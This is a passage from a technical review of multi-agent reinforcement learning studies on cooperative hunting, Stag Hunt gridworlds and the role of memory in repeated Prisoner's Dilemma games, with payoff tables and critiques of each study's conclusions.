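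A wolf may still do better alone, because finding a partner takes time. If hunting together makes each catch take three times as long, r_team must be more than three times r_lone to raise a wolf's reward per step.

Each wolf was an independent DQN agent. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger relative to r_lone, and when the capture radius was larger. Some wolves met first and then went after the prey together, while others found the prey and waited beside it until their partner arrived.

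The measure of cooperation was the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture. An average of 1.6 means that 60% of captures involved both wolves. The effect of the radius is hard to interpret, because more captures count as joint when the radius is larger, even if the wolves don't change their behaviour. The effect of the group reward doesn't have this problem, because changing the reward doesn't change how captures are counted.

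Larger neural networks led to fewer lone captures in Wolfpack but more firing at the other agent in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because an agent must keep track of its partner, which a lone hunter can ignore. In Gathering, aggression is harder because hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than collecting apples peacefully.

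A replay buffer of a million transitions also led to fewer lone captures than one of 100,000, although it holds older data. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger buffer gives each wolf more experience of its partner. The older data evidently did little harm, perhaps because the partner's behaviour changed slowly.

### A payoff table from trained policies

Leibo and colleagues built a payoff table from trained policies, as they had for Gathering, to find out what kind of dilemma a hunt presents. They took cooperative policies from wolves trained with a large radius and group reward, and defecting policies from wolves trained with a small radius and group reward. They kept drawing new pairs of policies until the average rewards settled, then checked whether the table met the conditions for a social dilemma.

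Wolfpack produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, a Stag Hunt or no dilemma, depending on the radius and the group reward.

The table covers only switches between ready-made policies, so a pair of policies can be an equilibrium of the table even if a player could gain by learning a third policy. It also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a larger network makes agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents have to learn how to cooperate at the same time as they learn whether to.

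### Chasers and blockers

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) looked for a more demanding kind of cooperation, in which predators take different roles. One, two or three predators chased a single prey around a square area without obstacles. The predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. A catch earned 1 point either for the predator that made it (individual reward) or for every predator (shared reward). This distinction doesn't apply to a lone predator, so there were 15 conditions, three with one predator and twelve with two or three.

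Each agent, including the prey, trained its own network for a million episodes using DQN with three standard improvements. Each agent's replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, a tenth of the default in Wolfpack.

Predators at least as fast as the prey succeeded almost every time, even alone (in 99% of episodes, for example), so they had almost nothing to gain from a partner. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone, and adding predators helped a great deal.

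More predators would succeed more often even without cooperating, so the researchers compared the results with a prediction for independent hunters. If one predator succeeds with probability p, then n predators with independent chances succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.2, for instance, two predators would succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The slow teams did much better than their predicted rates, except for the team of two predators with individual rewards.

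In slow pairs with a shared reward, one predator chased the prey while the other stayed in a small region and blocked its escape. The researchers mapped how often each agent visited each part of the area and correlated each predator's map with the prey's. With individual rewards, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78, so both predators visited much the same places as the prey. With a shared reward, they were 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker.

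Sharing the reward was important for pairs of predators but made little difference to the success of three slow predators. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that one reason is the small area, where predators can trap the prey against a wall or in the path of another predator even when each hunts for itself.

As in Simple Tag, the predators' success could depend on how well the prey had learned. To test this, ten people each controlled the prey with a joystick for 50 episodes in every slow condition. The predators again succeeded more often in larger groups, so their policies worked against prey not seen in training. However, an episode also counted as a success if the prey left the area, so the success rate isn't purely a capture rate.

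The ten random seeds may not show that training reliably produces these roles. According to the paper's methods, the seeds set different starting positions for the test episodes, with 100 episodes per seed. The paper doesn't describe training ten separate teams per condition. If only one team was trained per condition, the very small error bars show that a trained team behaves consistently, not that a newly trained pair would also produce a blocker.

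### What the predators needed to know

The predators had no memory. Each policy received only the agent's current position and the current relative positions and velocities of the others. The researchers also wrote simple rules for a pair of predators, such as "chase", "take a shortcut" and "ambush", which depended only on current positions and movements. Predators that followed these rules hunted similarly to the trained ones, which supports the idea that a pair can divide roles without memory.

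But the current state included velocities, so an agent could see where the others were heading without inferring it from at least two observations. The agents could also see the full state, so the experiment doesn't show that predators could do without memory if they lost sight of the prey or of each other.

The first version of Tsutsui and colleagues' paper argued that collaborative hunting doesn't require advanced cognition, such as modelling what other hunters can do. Reviewers objected that a network without an explicit model of its partners may still have an implicit one in its weights. The researchers agreed that this is difficult to rule out and narrowed their claim to the absence of any explicit mechanism for theory of mind, the ability to reason about others' mental states.

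The objection matters less for the question of memory. An implicit model would be general knowledge about partners, acquired during training and fixed afterwards, so it wouldn't let a predator remember what its current partner did ten seconds ago.

The shared reward also limits what the experiment shows about social dilemmas. Because every predator earns the same point for a catch, none can gain by failing to cooperate, so the predators face a team problem rather than a Stag Hunt.

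### Hunting in the same place without working together

Selfish PPO agents may also hunt in groups. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ritz, Ratke and colleagues trained two or three independent predators in a world whose edges wrap around, so the predators couldn't corner prey against a wall. A catch was worth 10 points, split equally among the predators within a certain distance. They counted a catch as cooperative if all the predators were within that distance, and averaged the results over 20 separately trained models.

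With two predators and ten prey, the share of cooperative catches rose from 22% to 96% as the predators' speed fell from 0.05 to 0.03 (the prey moved at 0.08). Joint catches also became more common when the prey could see twice as far and so flee earlier. With three predators, all three were present at no more than 59% of catches, even in the most favourable setting.

These figures don't necessarily measure teamwork. Because the reward is split, hunting together raises both predators' rewards only if the pair catches more prey than the two would separately. But a predator can also follow its partner and collect 5 points for each catch without contributing, which the figures also count as cooperation. They also ignore failed hunts. When predators starved after 500 steps without a catch, the slowest ones failed in about nine out of ten episodes, yet at least 97% of their few catches were joint.

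Atif and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether predators gained from hunting as a pair. They predicted, based on earlier work on collaborative hunting, that predators slower than their prey would coordinate more. They found the opposite on the small grid. Compared with random predators, trained ones caught prey together most often at equal speed and least often when the prey were faster. Limiting the predators' stamina usually reduced joint catches further.

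Atif and colleagues' results may conflict less with Tsutsui and colleagues' than they seem to. Atif and colleagues' independent predators each earned points for their own catches, and slow pairs with individual rewards were the exception in Tsutsui and colleagues' study too. Atif and colleagues suggest that a predator that holds back to cut off the prey's escape, instead of rushing at it, helps the team but may lose its own catch. A shared reward removes that disadvantage but isn't sufficient by itself, because Atif and colleagues' centrally trained predators learned from the team's total reward and coordinated no better. Learning with tables may also have made roles harder to discover.

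### Eight versions of a small Stag Hunt

Slow predators hunt together because they can't succeed alone. In a Stag Hunt, agents also have a safe alternative, and they sometimes choose it even when hunting would earn a far larger reward. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 by 5 grid. Agents that reached the stag together got 25 points each. An agent that reached it alone lost 1 point, and a plant was worth 2. Each agent stopped moving once it received a reward, and the episode ended when both had received one.

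The researchers varied whether the agents started in the two upper corners or at random positions, whether the stag started in the centre or at a random position, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. They trained independent PPO agents, with no shared parameters, five times in each of the eight variants.

| Stag's movement | Agents' start | Stag's start | What the agents learned |
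|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the nearest agent | Corners or random | Centre or random | Joint hunting and some foraging, in all four variants |
| Random | Corners | Random | Joint hunting and some foraging |
| Random | Corners | Centre | Foraging |
| Random | Random | Centre | Foraging |
| Random | Random | Random | Foraging |

In the last three variants, the agents' combined reward rarely rose above 4, the value of two plants. Yasir and colleagues then tuned PPO's settings for these variants and trained for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, but the agents still foraged. The search was limited, with only five trials per variant to tune seven settings at once, but it did include entropy bonuses of 0.05 to 0.3, whereas the main experiment had none.

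Pretraining with different rewards worked better. For the first 500 iterations, plants were worth nothing and agents lost half a point for every step. The researchers then restored the original rewards for another 500 iterations, and the agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more than foragers. Both changes encourage hunting, so the experiment doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

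### Is foraging really the safer equilibrium?

Yasir and colleagues conclude that randomness in the environment creates uncertainty, which drives agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. To support this, they used Leibo and colleagues' method, taking hunting policies from the pretrained agents and foraging policies from the agents trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the first player's average rewards in the three variants where agents foraged. The last column gives the belief threshold. Hunting is the better choice when the probability that the partner will hunt is above this threshold.

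| Agents' start, stag's start | Both hunt | Hunts, partner forages | Forages, partner hunts | Both forage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners, centre | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Random, centre | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| Random, random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

Each variant is a Stag Hunt, as Yasir and colleagues say. They use "risk-dominant" for the equilibrium that avoids the worst payoff, whatever the threshold. Under the usual definition, foraging is risk-dominant only if the threshold is above 0.5. Even in the last variant, when the partner hunts half the time, a hunter earns 4.40 on average and a forager 1.96. By this definition, hunting together is therefore both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant equilibrium in all three variants.

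This difference changes what the theory predicts. If agents only had to choose between these two finished policies and learned by gradient ascent, between 93% and 98% of starting points would lead them to hunt. The risk of hunting without a partner is therefore far from enough to explain why they foraged in all three variants.

The claim that the foragers reached an equilibrium is more plausible, although the paper's argument for it is weak. Yasir and colleagues reason that two foragers earn slightly less than 2, so departures from foraging must only reduce their reward. That doesn't test what a player could gain by switching policies. A better argument is that an agent whose partner always forages can hardly earn more than the 2 points for a plant. The foragers already averaged 1.87 or more, so neither had much to gain by changing its policy while the other kept foraging.

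Another result counts against fear as the cause. The researchers also trained a single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It failed in the same three variants even though it had no partner to mistrust, so whatever prevents hunting there must also affect a single learner.

### Rare success as the cause

A more likely explanation is that agents seldom catch the stag together while they are still exploring. Suppose that early in training, both agents and the stag are equally likely to be on any of the 25 cells, independently of one another. An agent that meets the stag then has its partner on the same cell 4% of the time, so the encounter is worth on average

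0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04 points.

A plant is worth 2, so the stag is the better choice only if the partner is there more than 3/26 of the time, or about 12%.

If the other agent goes on to find a plant whenever it misses the stag, an encounter gives the pair 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × (−1 + 2) = 2.96 points on average, compared with 4 for two plants. So the policy that controls both agents would also learn to avoid the stag before it learned to catch it.

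The belief threshold of 0.10 to 0.19 doesn't apply to untrained agents, because it comes from agents that already know how to hunt. Untrained agents choose single moves rather than a whole hunting policy, and a move towards the stag usually ends badly.

At the start of training, this calculation would be much the same if the stag followed the agents, yet the agents learned to hunt in all four variants where it did. This is probably because they could improve more easily. A stag that approaches the nearest agent will come to two agents that stand together, so they only have to learn to meet. When the stag moves randomly, both agents have to reach it and guess its next cell correctly at the same moment.

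Even the pretrained hunters often failed to catch the stag together. Since an agent that misses the joint catch gets between −1 and 2, their average rewards imply that they succeeded in roughly 58 to 63% of episodes in the easiest of the three variants and 28 to 36% in the hardest.

The number of random elements predicts the results poorly. Agents that started in the corners learned to hunt a randomly moving stag when its starting position was random, but not when it always started in the centre, four steps from each of them. A random start sometimes places the stag close to both agents, which may have given them enough early success to learn from. Such starts also occur when everything is random, yet agents in that setting foraged instead, so this can't be the full explanation. Perhaps fixed starting corners made these starts easier to learn from.

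Other small Stag Hunts also suggest that early experience matters. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents failed to learn to hunt a fleeing stag, which they attributed to how rarely the agents caught it together. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), selfish PPO agents that started near the hares on a 4 by 4 grid learned to catch hares very early in training. Agents with an added aversion to letting their partner down learned to hunt the stag whether they started near it or near the hares.

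Yasir and colleagues don't report how often their agents caught the stag together early in training, so the claim that these catches were rare is an inference. Researchers could test it by counting the catches, or by starting both agents beside the stag in some episodes without changing the rewards. If rare early success is why the agents don't learn to hunt together, a modest number of such episodes should be enough to get them started.

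### Where risk does seem to matter

The size of the penalty can still decide the outcome when agents are able to find the stag. *AllenAct* (2020), which introduces a software framework for training simulated agents, reproduces Peysakhovich and Lerer's gridworld Stag Hunt. In that game, a joint catch gives each agent 5 points, a plant gives 1, and meeting the stag alone costs g points. If we treat the hunt as a single choice, the belief threshold is

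(1 + g) / (5 + g).

Hunting is the better choice for an agent when the chance that its partner hunts is above 27% at a penalty of g = 0.5, 33% at g = 1, 43% at g = 2 and 50% at g = 3. The agents hunted together at the three lower penalties and collected plants at g = 3. They switched close to the 50% threshold, where hunting stops being risk-dominant, as the theory predicts. The match may be partly luck, since the real game lasts many steps and an agent can collect several plants in the time it takes to catch a stag.

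The risk also depends on how much agents can see of each other's choices. In Gonzales and colleagues' larger Stag Hunt, hares were easier to find because they were close to the starting positions, while stags were in the corners. Agents with little risk aversion nevertheless settled on stags. They could see whether their partner was already carrying a stag or a hare, so they had to guess much less, like the firefighters who could watch each other choose equipment. However, the Stag Hunt agents weren't independent learners, and separately trained agents might not have settled on stags.

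### No study crosses memory with the algorithm

None of these experiments compares DQN, A2C and PPO at several memory lengths in the same hunt, and no other published hunting study appears to. Comparing results across the studies can't replace such an experiment, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

| Study | Algorithm | Memory in the policy | Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | DQN | None | One wolf can catch the prey, two earn more |
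| Tsutsui and colleagues | DQN with improvements | None, but sees velocities | One predator can catch the prey |
| Ritz and colleagues | PPO | None | One predator can catch the prey, reward split |
| Yasir and colleagues | PPO | None | The stag takes two agents |
| *AllenAct* | Actor-critic | Recurrent network | The stag takes two agents |

The tasks, not only the algorithms, may explain why the DQN agents in the table learned to hunt together and the PPO agents didn't. The DQN agents faced prey that one hunter could catch, so they could learn to chase first and to cooperate later, whereas Yasir and colleagues' PPO agents got nothing from the stag until both had reached it. Nesterov-Rappoport (2022), in *The Evolution of Trust*, trained DQN agents in low-risk and high-risk versions of the gridworld that Yasir and colleagues adapted. But Yasir and colleagues changed the rules and the stag's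 movement, so the two studies aren't a direct comparison of DQN with PPO.

Ritz and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, but only for a single predator that had to avoid eating its prey to extinction. The PPO predator kept more prey alive and usually caught more, without the two-stage training that DQN needed. Because there was only one predator, the comparison can't show how either algorithm responds to a partner that is also learning.

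It is also unclear whether recurrence helps agents learn to hunt cooperatively. *AllenAct*'s agents remembered earlier steps and learned to hunt, but they also shared the layers that processed their observations and memory, and that sharing alone could have helped them coordinate.

Yasir and colleagues argued that lack of memory didn't explain their agents' failure. Their stronger argument is that agents with the same inputs did hunt together after pretraining, so memory wasn't essential. They also argued that a one-shot game has no past to remember, but an episode lasts many steps, even though each agent receives only one reward in it. The agents saw everyone's current position but not the previous one, so they couldn't tell directly whether the partner was walking towards the stag or towards a plant. Remembering the previous step would have shown them. Memory might therefore still have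 helped them to hunt more reliably or to learn without pretraining.

A proper test would train each algorithm on the same hunting task with no memory, with a few past observations, and with a recurrent network. The agents would need separate networks and the same number of training steps. Recording joint catches from the start of training would show whether memory helps agents discover cooperation or only helps them carry it out. The retraining check would show whether the final policies are close to an equilibrium.

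The closest test of memory length involves movement but no hunting. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), two independent learners cross a grid to a goal while trying not to block each other in a narrow central passage. Their moves sometimes slip and their observations are noisy. When each policy could use only the latest observation, the pair didn't learn to reach the goal, and its combined return stayed at about −19. With the last two or three observations, the return rose to about +5. The experiment measured return rather than distance from equilibrium, because measuring that distance exactly would require a best response covering about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible histories.

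## How memory of past moves affects cooperation in repeated games

In a repeated game, the payoffs are the same in every round and players see each other's moves after each round, so the game itself has no hidden features. Memory lets an agent respond to its partner's past behaviour, which can give the partner a reason to cooperate. The theorems described here concern equilibrium, while the experiments measured how often agents cooperated. One experiment also recorded the rules that agents learned, which we can check for equilibrium.

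### Why agents without memory learn to defect

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 25 if both defect and R if both cooperate, where the researchers set R to 32, 40 or 48. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12.

Suppose an agent without memory cooperates with probability x in every round, and its partner, also without memory, cooperates with probability y. The slope of the agent's expected payoff per round with respect to x is

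Ry + 12(1 − y) − 50y − 25(1 − y) = −[(50 − R)y + 13(1 − y)].

The terms in the square brackets are never negative and never both zero, so the slope is negative whatever the partner does. At R = 40 it ranges from −10 when the partner always cooperates to −13 when the partner always defects. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a partner without memory can't later react to a defection. The slope of the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ) times as steep, so a more patient agent has a stronger gradient towards defection.

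This argument applies to agents that follow the gradient. Kasberger and colleagues note that Q-learners without memory sometimes cooperate, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium in that case.

### What one remembered round makes possible

An agent that remembers one round can distinguish four situations, so its rule consists of an action for each, plus an opening move. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

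| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

An agent playing win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last action after a win (a payoff of R or 50) and changes it after a loss (25 or 12).

Grim trigger is the threat of permanent defection described earlier. With these payoffs, it can sustain cooperation if

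R/(1 − γ) ≥ 50 + 25γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ (50 − R)/25.

Win-stay-lose-shift forgives sooner. After one player defects, both defect for a round and then return to cooperation, so we only need to compare two rounds. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting once if

R + γR ≥ 50 + 25γ, or γ ≥ (50 − R)/(R − 25).

| R | Smallest γ for grim trigger | Smallest γ for win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | None (the formula gives 2.57) |
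| 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

At R = 32, one round of punishment is too mild to deter defection, however patient the players are.

Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, checked all 256 pairs of deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round. For each pair, they calculated the long-run value of every action in every situation and tested whether both players' rules always chose the better action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only three pairs can pass this test: both players always defect, both use grim trigger, or both use win-stay-lose-shift. Q-learners that settle on deterministic rules and have accurate values must therefore be using one of these pairs.

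Tit-for-tat fails this test, called subgame perfection, because the test covers every situation, including ones the players would never reach by following their rules. Suppose both use tit-for-tat and one has just defected. If the other retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns defecting and the retaliator earns 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on. If it cooperates instead, it earns R in every round. Retaliating is therefore optimal only if 50 + 12γ ≥ R(1 + γ). But when both are cooperating, the same comparison makes continuing to cooperate optimal only if R(1 + γ) ≥ 50 + 12γ. Both conditions hold only if the two sides are equal. Two patient tit-for-tat players that start by cooperating are still at a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require optimal play in situations that never arise.

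The rules also differ in how well cooperation survives exploration. If each agent acts at random in 10% of rounds, Meylahn and Janssen's method gives mutual cooperation in about 82% of rounds with win-stay-lose-shift, 25% with tit-for-tat and 2.5% with grim trigger. One random defection ends cooperation between grim-trigger players until both cooperate by chance in the same round, whereas win-stay-lose-shift players usually recover within two rounds. An agent that explores may therefore gain little experience of the cooperation that grim trigger could sustain.

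Learners can also fail to reach these equilibria because they update at the same time. If one player always defects and the other uses win-stay-lose-shift, each player's best response is to copy the other's rule. When both switch at once, they swap rules, and each again does best by copying the other. Meylahn and Janssen expect a falling learning rate to end such cycles.

Memory has different effects in the other two games. In the Stag Hunt, up to 16 pairs of one-round rules can be equilibria, depending on the payoffs, and Meylahn and Janssen classify 11 of them as conducive to mutual cooperation. In Chicken, they classify only one of 17 possible equilibria this way, the one in which both players use win-stay-lose-shift.

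### What longer memory adds and what it costs

Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes per round, so an agent that remembers k rounds can face 4ᵏ histories. A deterministic rule chooses one of two actions for each history, which gives 2 to the power 4ᵏ possible rules.

| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
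| 3 | 64 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A tabular Q-learner estimates two values per history, one for each action, rather than searching through these rules one by one. That makes 8, 32 and 128 values for memories of one, two and three rounds. But it must try both actions often enough in every history while its partner's behaviour is changing. The added difficulty of learning can outweigh the benefit of memory, as in the auction study, where fewer learning rates worked reliably when agents saw past bids.

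Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that if an agent's opponents all use at most the last K rounds, the agent has a best response that also uses only those rounds and never randomises. Because the opponents' strategies are fixed, an agent that treats those rounds as part of the state faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Against tit-for-tat, for example, an agent gains nothing by remembering more than one round.

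Zhu and Lin also prove that for every memory length there is a Nash equilibrium in which all agents use that length, although they may have to randomise. Because agents with longer memories can ignore the older rounds, any payoffs they can achieve at an equilibrium with a short memory are also possible at one with a longer memory. Longer memory can add better equilibria, but it also keeps the bad ones, including permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems don't establish which equilibrium learners will reach.

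These results assume that each opponent has one fixed rule. A learning opponent's next move depends on everything that has shaped its policy, possibly including events from long before the last K rounds. The best-response theorem also fails when an agent faces one of several possible opponents and doesn't know which. Suppose half of all partners use tit-for-tat and the rest cooperate at random half the time. A patient agent should cooperate with the first type and defect against the second, but a random partner can look like a tit-for-tat player for several rounds. Older rounds remain useful evidence of the partner's type, so the best response may require more memory than any fixed length provides. Zhu and Lin show that finding the best response is also computationally hard in general.

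### Q-learners and people in twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues combined the three values of R with discount factors (γ) of 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, making twelve games. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in all of them except the one with R = 32 and γ = 0.50.

In the main experiment, the Q-learners remembered one round. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs in each game and gradually reduced exploration. Through random choices alone, an agent would try each entry in its table about 20 times on average. Training ended when neither agent's rule had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The researchers then switched off learning and recorded another 1,000 rounds.

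The human results for eight of the games came from earlier laboratory studies. Kasberger and colleagues ran the other four games with 240 participants. Each participant played up to about 15 repeated games with changing partners. The discount factor was the probability that a game would continue after each round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative actions, first for the Q-learners and then for people.

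| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.90 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, where people cooperated in 60% of cases and the Q-learners almost never did. Both grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are equilibria in that game, so Q-learners can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists.

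The averages hide large differences between pairs. At R = 40 and γ = 0.90, the Q-learners cooperated 39% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that mean. Most pairs must therefore have cooperated nearly always or hardly ever. This spread helps explain why a 41-point gap between people and Q-learners wasn't statistically significant in that game, since the test compared ranks and there were only six independent groups of people.

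The human and Q-learner results aren't entirely comparable. The human averages include people's first attempts at the game, whereas the Q-learners were measured only after very long training. People also met new partners, while each Q-learner kept the same one. The Q-learners used tables rather than neural networks, so the results may not hold for DQN, A2C or PPO.

### The rules that Q-learners and people used

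When Q-learners remembered one round, Kasberger and colleagues could read each agent's rule from its Q-table. These are the percentages of agents that learned each rule in the four games most favourable to cooperation.

| Rule | γ = 0.90, R = 40 | γ = 0.90, R = 48 | γ = 0.95, R = 40 | γ = 0.95, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 7 | 56 | 9 | 64 |
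| Win-stay-lose-shift | 18 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 8 | 19 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 11 | 13 | 7 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 18 | 7 | 18 | 10 |

People played the same four games differently. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their variants accounted for 83 to 95% of the strategies that the researchers estimated from people's choices. The researchers found no sign that people used win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift.

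An agent using win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The rule became more common at R = 48 when γ rose from 0.90 to 0.95, which is why the Q-learners' cooperation rate fell from 66% to 60%.

The rule is not an equilibrium. At R = 48, two agents that use it average (48 + 25)/2 = 36.5 points per round. If one of them always defects instead, it alternates between 50 and 25 and averages 37.5. It gains only 1 point per round, which a Q-learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily miss. At R = 40 the gain is 5 points per round, and far fewer agents learned the rule.

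Kasberger and colleagues suggest how the rule arises. After a round of mutual defection, two agents that have been defecting may both come to assign cooperation a higher value than defection. If this happens at about the same time, each receives R for cooperating, which reinforces the choice. Defecting would yield a slightly higher payoff, but an agent that has rarely tried it there may still value it as if permanent mutual defection would follow, although its partner would actually cooperate again two rounds later. Consistent with this explanation, the rule became less common when the researchers kept exploration at 5% or more throughout. Changing the initial values in the tables made less difference.

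The zeros for grim trigger partly result from how the researchers classified the rules. Some agents had learned grim trigger but weren't cooperating when training ended. Since they would then defect forever, the researchers counted them as always defecting, and they report that such cases were relatively frequent. We would expect many of them, because one exploratory defection ends cooperation between grim-trigger players.

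### More memory, more exploration and new partners

Kasberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with two and three rounds of memory. They slowed the decline in exploration for agents with larger Q-tables, so that these agents would still try each entry about 20 times through random choices. In separate runs, they raised this number to 1,000. The next table gives the Q-learners' cooperation rates in per cent for the seven games in which they cooperated more than 3% of the time in at least one setting.

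| Game | 20 tries: 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 1,000 tries: 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.75, R = 48 | 31 | 23 | 22 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| γ = 0.90, R = 32 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.90, R = 40 | 39 | 42 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| γ = 0.90, R = 48 | 66 | 59 | 52 | 81 | 100 | 94 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 32 | 38 | 33 | 30 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 40 | 55 | 45 | 41 | 85 | 97 | 91 |
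| γ = 0.95, R = 48 | 60 | 49 | 46 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

In all seven games, agents with 20 tries per entry cooperated less when they remembered three rounds than when they remembered one. With 1,000 tries, a longer memory raised cooperation in the three games where cooperation was already high. In those games, Q-learners that remembered two or three rounds cooperated more than people did. But at R = 48 and γ = 0.75, three rounds of memory eliminated cooperation.

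Kasberger and colleagues describe memory as a second-order factor. Across all their settings, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated an average of 1.2 percentage points more than agents that remembered one, and agents that remembered three cooperated 0.2 points more. These small averages are misleading because they combine large effects in opposite directions. Whether longer memory raised or lowered cooperation depended on the payoffs and on how much the agents explored.

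More exploration also changed which rules the agents learned. With one round of memory, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common rule in the four most favourable games once random choices tried each entry 100 times or more. This fits its ability to recover from random moves. But at R = 32 and γ = 0.95, 92% of heavily exploring agents always defected. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium in that game too, although no discount factor is high enough to make it one. The only cooperative equilibrium there with one round of memory is grim trigger, which exploration disrupts.

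The learning rate had no consistent effect. In the four most favourable games, about 70% of agents always defected when it was 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. But at R = 40 and γ = 0.90, raising the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 cut cooperation from about 40% to 20%.

Agents that remember two or three rounds can follow too many different rules to classify by hand, so the researchers forced one agent to deviate a few times and inferred the other's rule from its reactions. The most common rules were always defecting and variants of tit-for-tat and win-shift-lose-shift. Win-stay-lose-shift nearly disappeared in this experiment, which used the lower level of exploration. At R = 40 and γ = 0.90, its share fell from 19% with one round of memory to less than 1% with two.

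Changing partners reduced cooperation. Results were similar to those of the main experiment when the same two agents played many separate games of random length and could learn an opening move. But when agents in groups of ten changed partners after every game, as people did in the laboratory, cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

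Changing partners probably makes it harder for two agents to start alternating by chance, and each new game gives grim-trigger players another opportunity to cooperate. But groups of ten also trained for longer, so the change of partners may not be the only cause. An agent with one round of memory also can't learn much about a new partner.

### DQN agents that choose their partners

In one study of neural-network agents, those with longer memory cooperated more, but the experiment changed more than memory. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) placed 900 agents on a grid. Each agent had its own two DQNs. One chose which of its four neighbours to play with, and the other chose whether to cooperate or defect against all of them. Two neighbours played only if both agreed to.

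Two cooperators got 1 point each, a defector facing a cooperator got b, and all other payoffs were zero, including the payoff for refusing to play. An agent facing a defector therefore got zero whether it cooperated, defected or refused to play. In the terms used earlier, greed was b − 1 and fear was zero, which makes this dilemma milder than the usual Prisoner's Dilemma.

With the longest memory, which the paper gives as four rounds, almost all agents cooperated at b = 1.2. They also preferred cooperative neighbours. Early in training, 77% of possible games between two cooperators took place, compared with 45% between two defectors. As a result, cooperators formed clusters that were hard for defectors to exploit.

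Longer memory helped most when the temptation to defect, b, rose slightly from 1.20 to 1.22. Agents with four rounds of memory continued to cooperate at a high rate, while cooperation among agents with the shortest memory fell from 64% to 19%. Ren and Zeng ran each setting five times.

A single setting controlled both the number of rounds the networks received as input and the weight of past payoffs in the reward. Agents with the shortest memory learned only from the current round's payoff, while those with longer memories learned from a weighted average of current and past payoffs. That average could have made learning steadier even if the networks had ignored the older moves. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to lengthen the input while keeping the reward the same.

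The length of the memory is also uncertain, since the paper's formula gives ten rounds for the setting meant to give four. The agents weren't fully independent during training, because their learning signal included the average payoff that other agents across the grid received for each action.

### Learning to cooperate by playing varied opponents

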